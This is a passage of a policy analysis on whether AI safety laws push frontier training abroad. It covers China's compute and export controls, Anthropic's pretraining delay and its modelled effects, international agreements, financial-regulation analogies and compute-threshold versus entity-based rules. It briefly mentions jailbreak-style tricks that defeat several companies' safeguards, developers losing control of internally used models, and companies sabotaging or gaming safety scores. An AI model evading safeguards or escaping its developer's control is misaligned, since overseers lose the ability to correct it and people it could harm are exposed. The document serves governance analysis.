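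The images show buildings and cooling equipment but not chips, so the estimate is rough. Its 90 percent interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. But Horinger still seems to be far behind, and Cottier and Bye expect it to stay there until at least 2028.

Even with seven percent of the largest site's computing power, Horinger could reach 10^26 operations in about 36 days if the whole site worked on one model as efficiently as the H100s in the earlier example. Colossus 2 would take two and a half days. So China has enough computing power for training runs that American law would count as frontier runs, but not for runs as large as the largest American ones. Horinger would probably need longer than 36 days in practice, because software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West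 on compute*.

China's main shortage is chips. It is building power plants so quickly that *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes electricity as its chief strength in AI. By the figures above, China has more than 40 percent as much data-centre capacity as the United States, but Parrack estimates it has about a ninth as much AI computing power. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia.

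The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* goes further and claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. The two estimates are hard to reconcile. A hundredfold increase from a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's present output would be four times that output, so for the claim to hold, Nvidia would have to grow more than eightfold by 2027. Huawei's shortfall is large on either estimate, and American companies are unlikely to move to a country that is short of chips for its own companies.

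### Export controls move training too

American export controls on advanced chips give Chinese developers a strong reason to train in other countries, regardless of those countries' safety rules. Epoch AI expects these developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's newest chips can still rent remote access to them, because American rules set no limit on how much cloud computing a customer may rent, as *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* explains. Both American cloud companies and providers in third countries offer this access. Nobody outside the industry knows how much of it Chinese developers use, since the providers do not publish the figure and apparently do not give it to the US government either. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington must require providers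 to identify their customers before it can tell how companies get around the chip rules.

Some chips may also reach China illegally. In early December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about an alleged diversion of chips to China through Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Hashim and colleagues report that Huang denied knowing about it. Possible diversion makes official sales figures an unreliable guide to where training happens, even if these allegations turn out to be exaggerated.

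All this makes it hard to measure how much training safety rules displace. Suppose training in South-East Asia doubled in the two years after the United States adopted a rule that applied according to where training took place. American developers avoiding the rule could have caused the increase, but so could Chinese developers renting chips they were not allowed to import, or a local surplus of cheap power.

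Looking only at American companies would help separate these causes, because export controls on China give them no reason to train in Malaysia. Researchers should compare these companies' runs just above the threshold with their runs just below it, since both face the same prices for power and chips. If the share trained abroad rose by 15 percentage points for the larger runs and 10 for the smaller ones, the rule would account for about five points of the larger runs' increase. The state laws now in force should produce no such difference, because a company gains nothing under them by training abroad.

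Export policy can change faster than safety law, which makes comparisons over time harder. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. If the US government allowed such sales in the year a safety law took effect, Chinese training would increase sharply for reasons unrelated to the law.

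Export controls also limit displacement. If a safety rule led American companies to buy fewer chips, prices would fall and foreign companies would normally buy more, much as cheaper deposits drew new lenders into the Korean market. Controls stop most of those chips from going to China. A country that relaxed its controls while tightening its safety rules would make it easier for rivals to take over the work.

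### Anthropic's six-week delay

The fourth event, replacement by a rival, can happen without anyone moving. A useful case is Anthropic's recent decision to delay its own training, which Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic put off pretraining, the long main run before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted more time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

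A reader's comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and been moving on to the next stage as it would have anyway. We can't tell from the public announcement whether that is true, though a false announcement would be risky because Anthropic's employees could expose it.

When the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the delay into its model of AI progress, its median estimate had dangerous capabilities arriving only two to three days later. Lifland (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026) thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

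The world gained only two or three days from Anthropic's 42-day delay, mainly because Anthropic's own research continues during the delay. Its staff can still run experiments, improve their algorithms and use existing models to help with the work, and the postponed run can then benefit from what they learn. The estimate would be small even if no rival existed, so the other 94 percent or so of the delay is not a measure of leakage to competitors.

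*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will reach milestones from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which means AI much better than the best humans at almost every mental task. The model is built around the automation of research, with each improvement speeding up the next as AI systems take over more of the work. A measure that keeps the best systems out of research, or leaves researchers with less computing power, therefore has a much larger effect in the model than one that delays a single training run.

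Amodei proposed a measure of the first kind, under which companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop its successors. Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested both versions in the AI Futures Project's model. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimated the effect of a measure of the second kind, a 15 percent cap on the computing used for research into new capabilities.

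| Measure | What it postpones | Modelled delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait with every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait with every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait with every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
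| 60-day wait with every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 percent cap on capabilities research | The rapid acceleration of AI progress | About 1 year | Larsen and Dean |

The waiting periods have a larger effect than the pretraining delay, partly because they apply repeatedly. But their effect is also limited because research continues during them. Gould and Bostock explain that a company would keep working with its best older model, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Their figures and Lifland's were calculated with the same model, so the agreement between them does not confirm that model, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide.

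The estimates give regulators reason to doubt rules that only postpone a training run, since such rules might gain very little time even if every company in the world obeyed them. The estimates are not evidence that foreign rivals would cancel out a safety law. To learn about that from Anthropic's delay, researchers would have to find out whether it led other companies to start their own runs earlier, spend more or hire more people, and the delay is not over yet.

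### How long before a rival takes over?

If a company voluntarily delays, its domestic competitors can overtake it. Amodei notes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law that bound all of them would remove that problem, and only foreign developers could then use the delay to catch up. Amodei estimates that they are no more than 6 to 12 months behind in most cases.

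Suppose a rule delays every American company by D months, and the best foreign developer is L months behind and keeps going at its own pace. The world then reaches the capability later by

whichever is smaller, D or L.

A six-week delay is much shorter than the time foreign developers would need to catch up, so it would hold back development by the full six weeks. If the delay were three years and foreign developers were nine months behind, they would catch up after nine months and the rule would lose the other 27 months of delay, a leakage rate of 75 percent. A single short delay would therefore cause hardly any foreign replacement of this kind, while a long national slowdown could cause a great deal.

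Foreign developers' progress depends partly on American progress, however. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker models to distil and weaker algorithms to steal. Chinese open-weight models now trail by a few months, and they may be that close partly because of American work. On this view, L would grow during a slowdown.

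Parrack reaches a similar conclusion from the supply of chips. A leading American laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. The speedup is roughly the square root of the computing advantage, so doubling a laboratory's computing would speed up its research by about 40 percent. An American company could therefore slow down considerably and still match a Chinese one. Chinese laboratories also lack spare chips, whereas foreign bank branches in Britain had money available to replace part of the lost lending.

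The argument could fail if China pooled its computing while American companies could not, if export controls collapsed, or if the United States lost its lead by accident, all of which Parrack considers. Theft is probably the most serious danger. If a foreign government can copy a finished model's weights, L falls almost to zero and the size of that government's data centres matters much less. A company that uses a delay to improve its security, as Anthropic says it is doing, could therefore lengthen the lead instead of using it up.

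A lab can lose customers to a foreign rival without dangerous development moving abroad. If a European bank switches from Claude to a Chinese model because Claude's release is delayed, the Chinese model doesn't become more dangerous. Development is displaced only if the extra revenue or attention leads the Chinese company to build something it otherwise wouldn't have built, or to build it sooner. While chips are scarce in China, extra revenue should have a limited effect.

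### Would common rules stop it?

People disagree about whether foreign developers would take the place of American ones largely because they disagree about how long a slowdown needs to be. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he opposes a complete pause partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so Lifland concludes that the United States would probably need an agreement with China.

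In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The signatories point out that each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

An agreement would need a common threshold, but proposals differ widely. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found suggestions of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The highest equals the European threshold. At the rental prices assumed earlier, a run of 10^21 FLOP costs about $1,400, so the lowest threshold would cover student projects. Scholefield and colleagues favour a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development above the threshold if the risks were unacceptable. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues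 at MIRI propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and ban some research. Their proposal includes verification because the two countries don't trust each other.

A country could still refuse to join and use lax rules to attract developers. To prevent this, Belfield proposes an international agency that would certify each country's rules for frontier AI. Countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips, so developers who moved there would have nothing to train on. Belfield thinks this is practical because only one to three companies worldwide can perform many of the steps in the chip supply chain. By comparison, 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the controlled goods used in nuclear technology.

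The scheme has the same gaps as today's export controls. A country without a certificate could rent computing power from a certified country, smuggle chips, or buy them from Huawei. Writing in 2024, Belfield also assumed that dangerous training would continue to need enormous data centres, but acknowledged that better algorithms or distributed training would weaken the case for the scheme.

China is the hardest country to include in an agreement on common rules. Belfield would offer chips as a reward for adopting the rules, but Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Keeping the controls might be wise for other reasons, but it removes the main benefit China would get from Belfield's agreement.

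Around the Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help the two governments handle an accident, but it would not require a developer in either country to test a model or delay a training run.

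## Why do some financial economists want rules for the whole system, and does their argument fit AI?

An agreement between countries would leave developers fewer places to escape the rules. Some financial economists want to close similar gaps within each country. They think a rule that covers only banks will push business towards lenders it doesn't cover, so regulators should oversee the risk whichever firms take it on. This argument has begun to appear in proposals for AI, though it depends on features of lending that AI development only partly shares.

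### The boundary problem

An effective rule stops a bank from doing something profitable, which lowers its returns. Firms just outside the rule then offer better returns, so money and customers move to them. Goodhart (2008) argued in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* that this happens under almost any system of financial regulation.

*The fundamental principles of financial regulation* (Brunnermeier, Crockett, Goodhart and colleagues, 2009) describes what happens when rules cover only some firms. Banks set up their own companies outside the boundary of regulation, as many did before 2007. When those companies got into trouble, much of the loss came back to the banks, and many supervisors had not realised how heavily the banks relied on them. The boundary can also make a crisis worse. In good times, investors move money to less regulated firms, which pay more. In a panic, they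 rush to move it back to the protected banks, and the firms they leave have to sell their assets for whatever they can get.

Britain went through a version of this in the 1970s. Regulatory and other constraints on the main banks had left much property lending to smaller "fringe" banks. When the property market collapsed in autumn 1973, the fringe banks collapsed with it. The Bank of England organised a rescue of the better ones, and a 1979 law extended regulation to all banks.

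Brunnermeier and colleagues consider it unworkable to regulate every financial firm alike or to regulate none, though either would remove the boundary between regulated and unregulated firms. They would rather put that boundary where customers can't easily move across it. They also want rules that constrain banks mainly during booms, so that banks have less reason to look for ways around them at other times.

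These economists suggest supervising only hedge funds above a certain size. Most funds would stay small to avoid supervision, and some would cluster just below the limit. The economists would welcome that, because a small fund can usually fail without hurting anyone else. This reasoning doesn't fit compute thresholds well. A hedge fund that stays at a tenth of its potential size is much less dangerous to the system, but a developer that cuts a training run from 1.2 × 10^26 operations to 9 × 10^25 still ends up with nearly the same model.

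They also say that a rule nobody tries to avoid may be ineffective. So if researchers looked for avoidance of California's disclosure law and found none, that would not necessarily be good news.

### Same loan, same rule

Hanson, Kashyap and Stein (2011), in *A Macroprudential Approach to Financial Regulation*, begin with the difference between protecting a bank and protecting the financial system. If a bank with $100 of assets and $6 of capital loses $2, it has $98 of assets and $4 of capital left. To get back to a 6 percent ratio of capital to assets, it can raise $2 from shareholders or sell about $31 of its assets, since $4 is 6 percent of $66.67. Either works for a microprudential regulator, who wants only to keep this bank from failing. But a macroprudential regulator, who wants to keep the whole system safe, would much rather the bank raise capital, because if many banks sell at once,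 prices crash and companies can't get loans.

Lenders that aren't banks can start the same kind of sale. Before 2008, hedge funds and others bought securities backed by car loans and credit card debt, mostly with borrowed money. For highly rated securities, they had to put up only about 2 percent of the price, a down payment called a haircut. A fund buying $1 billion of securities needed $20 million of its own. During the crisis haircuts rose above 50 percent, so the same fund needed more than $500 million and had to sell if it couldn't find the money. New issues of such securities, which had averaged at least $50 billion a quarter before the crisis, fell to just over $2 billion in the last quarter of 2008.

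Capital rules for banks alone would not have prevented this. Hanson and colleagues therefore want similar requirements for the same credit exposure, whoever holds it. A bank that keeps a consumer loan must already hold capital against it. If the bank packages the loan into a security and sells it, the buyer would have to maintain a minimum haircut. This is a perimeter-wide rule, which applies to an activity or risk wherever it occurs in the system. It would reduce the incentive to move the loan and make the loan less dangerous if it moved anyway.

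These economists don't think higher capital requirements are very expensive. By their estimate, an increase of ten percentage points would add only 0.25 to 0.35 points to loan rates. But their greatest long-run worry is that lending will move elsewhere, because large banks compete mainly on how cheaply they can raise money. Banks earn about 1.25 percent a year on their assets. A cost disadvantage of 0.2 points would take 16 percent of that, and a bank that tried to pass the cost on to customers might lose most of its business. A carmaker with the same disadvantage could make up for it with better engineering or a stronger brand.

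The case for perimeter-wide rules depends on several premises:

- Someone outside the boundary can supply a close substitute for whatever regulated firms stop supplying.
- Regulators can measure the risk in the same way whoever carries it.
- Harm that begins outside the boundary spreads to everyone else.

Little business moves to unregulated firms if customers can't easily substitute them for regulated ones. Without a common measure, regulators can't hold all firms to the same standard. If the harm from an unregulated firm's failure stays outside the regulated sector, regulators can let that firm fail. According to Brunnermeier and colleagues, British bank regulators were relieved when foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, a large London office project, presumably because any losses would fall on other countries' banks.

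Sometimes regulators can't reach lenders outside the rules. *Markets, Banks and Shadow Banks* (Martinez-Miera and Repullo, 2018) studies that case with a theoretical model in which a bank checks its borrowers more carefully when more of its own capital is at stake. Investors want proof of that capital. A supervisor certifies it cheaply, but only for banks that follow the rules, and other banks have to pay more for private certification. When the rules tighten, the loans that stay in regulated banks become safer. The borrowers who leave get less scrutiny and default more often, so the system as a whole can become riskier. In the model, the best policy is to require less capital for loans to the borrowers most likely to leave. This is nearly the opposite of extending the rules to cover loans made outside regulated banks, and it makes sense only if regulators can't extend them.

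There is little direct evidence that wider rules reduce migration. Petrou (2024), a consultant on financial regulation, wrote to clients that nonbanks have a considerably lower market share in most other major markets because regulators there cover them too, but the memo gives no figures.

### The case for regulating institutions

Other experts think much of the danger comes from particular firms. They favour entity-based rules, which apply to a company based on what kind of organisation it is, such as a large bank. Activity-based rules apply to an activity, such as lending. A diagram from the IMF (2014) shows that both approaches leave gaps. Regulators who cover only banks miss loans that move to an insurer, and those who cover only lending miss a bank's move into a new business.

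Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz (2018), in *Complementary Macroprudential Regulation of Nonbank Entities and Activities*, use the insurer AIG to argue that entity-based rules are necessary. AIG nearly failed in 2008 because its derivatives business and its securities lending made each other more dangerous. A regulator looking at either activity by itself could have missed the problem. They also argue that regulators can identify a dangerous firm much more easily than they can predict which new activity will be dangerous, and that firms quickly find ways around activity-based rules. But they accept that activity-based rules work better when many firms make the same mistake at once. They want both kinds of rule, with a single regulator in charge of the activity-based ones.

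In *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (2022), Borio, Claessens and Tarashev, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, argue that regulators should set standards for an activity, such as payments, if it could break down on its own, and regulate firms if their failure would bring the activity down. Financial crises usually involve firms that combine risky lending with heavy or short-term borrowing, so the economists make entity-based rules the core of their approach and add activity-based ones for extra protection.

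They also show that an activity-based rule may not cover every firm that does the activity. For example, a limit on the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house may in practice apply only to banks, which leaves other lenders free to exceed it. They reject the idea that financial stability requires a level playing field, and argue that a macroprudential rule should be stricter for firms that matter more to the system, even if this puts those firms at a disadvantage. Hanson and colleagues would probably agree, since they welcomed extra capital requirements for the most important banks. The two camps disagree more about which gap is more urgent than about principles.

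*Fintech regulation* (2021), another paper from the Bank for International Settlements, argues there is a strong case for relying more on entity-based rules as technology companies move into finance. An article from the Cato Institute argues that macroprudential tools are oversold and cannot make up for banks holding too little capital.

In the United States, entity-based regulation of nonbanks has depended heavily on who is in office. After the 2008 crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which can place an individual nonbank under Federal Reserve supervision. The council designated AIG, Prudential, General Electric's finance arm and MetLife, but by 2018 three of the four were no longer designated. Money and Banking (2017) warned that making designation harder would also weaken its deterrent effect on firms the council had not yet designated. The Biden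 administration introduced its own framework, and in March 2026 the council proposed returning to most of the first Trump administration's version, according to Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026). Under the proposal, according to the U.S. Treasury, the council would designate a company only if an activity-based approach could not address the risk or had failed to.

### A Basel III for AI laboratories

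*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts the banking reforms to the models that AI companies use internally. Mehta argues that existing safety policies examine one model at a time, so nobody watches for dangers building up across the industry. For example, a trick that defeats one company's safeguards might also work against several other companies before any of them reacts. Under the proposal, companies and outside researchers would report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government clearinghouse, which would pass the reports to expert groups with response plans ready. The scheme would start as a voluntary pilot.

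Mehta then finds an AI counterpart for each of six banking mechanisms. Some of these mechanisms, such as living wills, come from other post-crisis reforms and not strictly from Basel III.

| Banking mechanism | Purpose in banking | Mehta's version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted capital | More capital behind riskier assets | More testing and independent audits for riskier deployments |
| Extra rules for the most important banks | Protect the system from their failure | Strictest standards for "Systemically Important AI Institutions" |
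| Countercyclical buffer | More capital when credit grows fast | Tighter controls when capabilities advance fast, looser ones in calmer periods |
| Public disclosure | Lets outsiders judge a bank's risk | Laboratories publish compute use, safety results and incident counts |
| Living wills | Plans for winding up a failed bank | Plans for shutting down or retiring a dangerous model |
| Technical expertise at central banks | Lets supervisors check what banks report | A government unit with AI experts who can check laboratories' claims |

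The counterpart of risk-weighted assets is a score called Effective Compute-at-Risk:

score = C × A × R,

where C is the model's effective training compute, A is how much it can do on its own, and R is how many users and systems it could affect. A and R run from zero to one, with one set by the most autonomous and the most widely used systems in the industry. A model with a C of 10^26, an A of 0.8 and an R of 0.5 would score 4 × 10^25. A high score would trigger stronger precautions, such as cutting the model off from networks or slowing its deployment. So would a lack of testing. An hour of testing by an outsider who could use the model only through its public interface would count for a fifth as much as an hour with full access to the weights.

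Because R is measured against the industry leader, every other model's R falls by half if the most widely used model doubles its reach. The model in the example then drops to 2 × 10^25, although it is just as dangerous as before. Mehta considers it appropriate for the scale to move with the frontier. But it is a weakness for anyone worried about displacement, because displaced work is likely to end up behind the frontier.

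The tier for systemically important laboratories would depend on a company's total capabilities, its computing power and how much other organisations rely on it, rather than on any single model. Small and open-source projects would face little paperwork. The proposal is macroprudential in that it involves monitoring the whole industry and is strictest with the largest firms. But it is not the perimeter-wide rule that Hanson and colleagues want, because a small developer with a dangerous model would not face the same requirements as a large one.

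Mehta warns that uneven adoption would create regulatory havens, and that strict rules could push work underground, into what the paper calls "shadow AI". To counter havens, Mehta recommends common minimum standards backed by export controls, starting with the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction. To counter shadow AI, the paper recommends a moving perimeter that covers only frontier projects and key suppliers of computing power, so that developers can't plan their training runs around a fixed threshold.

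A moving perimeter should reduce bunching, but it would still have a boundary. Mehta doesn't say how wide the perimeter should be. Suppose it covered models within a factor of ten of the largest, and frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year. A run as large as today's largest would then fall outside in about 17 months, even though its dangerous capabilities would be unchanged. Mehta also assumes that the major laboratories comply, and leaves developers who refuse for later work. That is reasonable for a pilot, but it sets aside much of the displacement problem.

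Banks have long manipulated risk-weighted assets by choosing favourable assumptions for their internal models. Regulators responded by limiting how far those models can lower the total. If the standard formula gives a bank $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, the bank can't use its own model to bring the figure below $72.5 billion. Mehta expects laboratories to game the new scores too, and wants standard scoring tables and outside audits to limit this.

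### Differences that make displacement less likely

A company that loses a bank loan can build the same factory with an insurer's money, but a frontier training run has no such easy replacement. For work that needs such a run, a compute threshold therefore puts the boundary roughly where Brunnermeier and colleagues recommend, at a point where substitution is hard. This protection lasts only until open-weight models catch up, and it does little against someone who can get a single dangerous skill by fine-tuning.

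AI companies also resemble carmakers more than banks. Their customers care about what a model can do, and a small difference in cost rarely decides a sale. The compliance costs estimated earlier for a 10^26 run are about 1 percent of the cost of renting the chips. At the recent pace, AI model prices fall by that much in about two days. Few developers would leave the regulated side of the boundary to save that much. Requiring approval before release would give them a stronger reason to leave, because they compete on capability and a month's delay would hold back their newest model.

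Firms outside the regulatory boundary often depend on firms inside it, which gives regulators some leverage in both finance and AI. Hedge funds borrow from banks, and laboratories that distil a stronger model need access to it. Brunnermeier and colleagues doubt that cutting such links would work in finance, because a foreign bank could lend instead. Similarly, most developers who modify existing models could use an open-weight model from abroad, though it would be less useful to a laboratory trying to copy the best closed model.

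### Differences that make it worse

If a fund makes a loan instead of a bank, there is still only one loan, and the fund can't lose more on it than it lent, whereas model weights can be copied without limit. Suppose a rule stops 100 dangerous projects and one of them moves to a developer who publishes the weights. The leakage rate, L, is only 0.01. But if so many people run copies that this one release is 150 times as risky as one of the original projects (an invented figure for k), then L × k is 1.5 and the rule has increased total risk. In many cases k would be far lower, because people can already download similar models and one more adds little. Copying makes displacement worse only when work moves from developers who keep their weights private to those who publish them or fail to protect them.

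In a financial panic, a central bank can act as lender of last resort and supply as much money as the system needs. Mehta points out that no comparable remedy exists once a dangerous AI system has spread. The nearest equivalent is switching the model off, which a company can do only while the model runs solely on its own servers. That option is lost when work moves to an open-weight developer. Advance planning would still help. Paech, in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, contrasts the chaotic handling of Lehman Brothers with the more orderly response to Silicon Valley Bank, where the authorities had procedures ready. A similar plan could help hospitals and power companies survive an AI-assisted cyberattack, but it wouldn't let anyone recall the model.

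Banks also benefit from being regulated. Deposit insurance makes it cheaper for them to raise money, and in Martinez-Miera and Repullo's model, regulation gives them cheap certification. Compute-threshold laws offer developers very little in return, so a developer near the threshold has little besides reputation to weigh against the burden of being covered.

Measurement is a further problem. A loan has a value in dollars and a bank's accounts have to balance, but as Mehta notes, auditors have no balance sheet to check for AI capability. Markets don't continuously reprice a lab's safety risk either. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) acknowledges that any useful threshold will be a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure. A haircut rule can apply to each new owner of a security because each one needs financing and keeps accounts, but someone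 running a downloaded model at home doesn't need to do either.

Financial regulators know which firms to measure. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), most financial firms need authorisation before they can offer a service, whereas under current law anyone with enough chips can begin a training run. Financial regulators still missed a great deal. By Paech's account, they could see almost none of the roughly $60 trillion shadow banking sector before 2008. Paech proposes imposing reporting duties early and treating activities alike when they do the same thing and create the same risks.

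The premise that harm from activity outside the rules spreads to everyone fits AI at least as well as it fits finance. Losses at a nonbank reach other people through falling prices and unpaid debts, if they reach them at all. A cyberattack or an engineered virus made with an AI model can reach its victims directly, wherever the developer trained the model, so no regulator could view a dangerous foreign model the way British regulators viewed Canary Wharf.

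This strengthens the case for wide rules, but agreeing on them may be harder than it was in finance. Paech notes that financial supervisors could unite around stability after 2008, while governments disagree over what digital regulation is for, with privacy, competition, free expression and innovation as competing aims. That may be too pessimistic for the most serious AI risks, because governments that disagree about free expression can still all want to prevent an engineered pandemic.

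### Where the danger sits in AI

Borio and colleagues' test, whether trouble starts with an activity or with a firm, gives different answers for different AI risks. If someone steals a frontier model's weights, or a developer loses control of a model it uses internally, the trouble starts inside one company. It may also come from a combination of factors, as it did at AIG. For example, a very capable model, broad access to the company's computers and weak security might each be tolerable alone but not together. Only a few companies are in this position and regulators already know which ones, so entity-based rules suit the problem well. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also favors regulating the company, because individual models go out of date so quickly.

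Fraud and hacking with downloaded models are closer to the activity-based case. No developer has to fail for the harm to happen, and if one stops supplying a suitable model, others will continue. Rules for a few large companies would miss most of this harm even if they pushed no development elsewhere.

A capability can also move from one category to the other. When only three companies can build a model that finds serious software flaws, regulators can concentrate on those companies. As the compute required falls, hundreds of organisations may be able to afford to build one within a few years, and a regulator still watching only the original three would miss most of the risk.

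## What would wider rules for AI look like, and what would they cost?

Members of Congress, companies and advocacy groups have proposed several ways to make the rules cover more of the dangerous work. Regulators could lower the compute threshold, regulate large developers as organisations, test what models can do, collect reports from the companies that supply computing power, or place duties on people who modify and use models. They could also prepare for harm they can't prevent. Most of these options would burden some people who pose no danger.

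### Moving the threshold

As algorithms improve, a compute threshold has to fall to keep covering the same capability. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, directs officials to set each threshold at the level "best calculated" to cover developers who present catastrophic risk, but allows them only to raise the thresholds.

Congress could fix that by changing a few words. The rule would still lag behind the technology, because any change takes effect at least 180 days after publication. Epoch AI's best guess is that compute needs fall tenfold each year, so they would drop by about two thirds in those 180 days.

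*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would let the regulator adjust the threshold as compute becomes a worse guide to capability. It also calls for keeping coverage focused on the frontier. These two aims soon conflict. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, a threshold that follows the frontier rises from 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in two years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a threshold that follows today's dangerous capabilities drops to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP over the same period, less than 1/200 of the frontier threshold.

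ARI's blueprint also covers only developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. If rental prices fall in line with recent improvements in chips, a training run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP will cost about $7 million two years from now. A company that trained only one such model would be exempt no matter how low the regulator set the compute threshold.

Without a spending test, a lower threshold would cost small developers proportionally more. If The Future Society's assumptions also hold for smaller models, compliance at 10^24 FLOP would cost about €750,000. That is roughly half the $1.4 million rental bill, compared with about 1 percent at 10^26. Under the simple cost model used earlier, developers planning runs of up to 2.2 times the 10^24 threshold would be tempted to shrink them to stay below it, compared with 1.15 times at 10^26. A much lower threshold could therefore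 cause more of the avoidance it was meant to stop.

A dispute over startups began in October 2026, after Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. David Sacks, a venture investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected in a post that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), which quotes the post, puts the draft's threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticises the draft's provisions on evaluators, courts and state laws but does not discuss its threshold. Neither article mentions a revenue or spending test. If the draft has one, Sacks's objection is much weaker.

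If it has none, Sacks is right that the bill would reach more companies over time. A 10^25 FLOP run costs about $14 million in rented chips today and might cost $6 million in two years, which many startups could afford. But "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, since most startups build products on other companies' models and never train a large one. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 released models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and some developers will have made several of them. Anthropic has promised to revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), but the change Hashim describes concerns the bill's effect on state laws, not whom it covers.

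### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Dean Ball predicted that decentralised training would defeat compute thresholds. He and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, later argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that a law should apply to large AI developers based on the kind of organisation they are, rather than on their individual models. The law should then cover all of the organisation's risky activities.

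Proposals for wider rules start from the weaknesses of training compute as a trigger. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the larger o1 in mathematics and coding within months, yet it was probably trained with less than 10^26 operations. Models like these also improve when they use more computation to answer a question, which a training threshold doesn't count. By 2025, industry observers thought that training after the main run took 10 to 20 percent of total training compute, up from about 1 percent when legislators first proposed compute thresholds.

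Even counting the operations is difficult. A law has to specify whether to include work repeated after a training run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, failed experiments, and the computing used to generate training data. If a model kept learning after release, it would be hard to separate training from use. Two states could answer these questions differently, so one state's law might cover a model that the other's does not. Developers would also have an incentive to choose whichever counting method kept them below the threshold.

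Much of the danger lies outside any single model. A developer might fail to protect a powerful new algorithm, allowing a foreign government to steal it and train its own models. An employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company with two models. One is a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and the other is much weaker but has that knowledge. Together they could be dangerous, but a regulator checking one model at a time might pass both.

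Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI company resembles a bank, because its models change constantly and depend on its security and monitoring. A bank's products can become risky overnight if something goes wrong inside the bank, so American law often regulates the bank itself. They contrast this with medicine, where regulators approve individual drugs because a drug doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory.

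Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. Legislators can follow company spending more easily than changes in training methods, and the law would need updating less often. It would also avoid disputes about when a modified model becomes a new one. Covered developers would report regularly on dangerous capabilities found in any of their models, and again before any major decision likely to add serious risk.

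This would close several of the gaps described earlier. A covered company couldn't avoid the rules by training a small model with just under 10^26 operations, distilling it from a private teacher model, or spending more computation on each answer. Nor could it avoid them by keeping a model in-house, if the law's duties extended to internal use.

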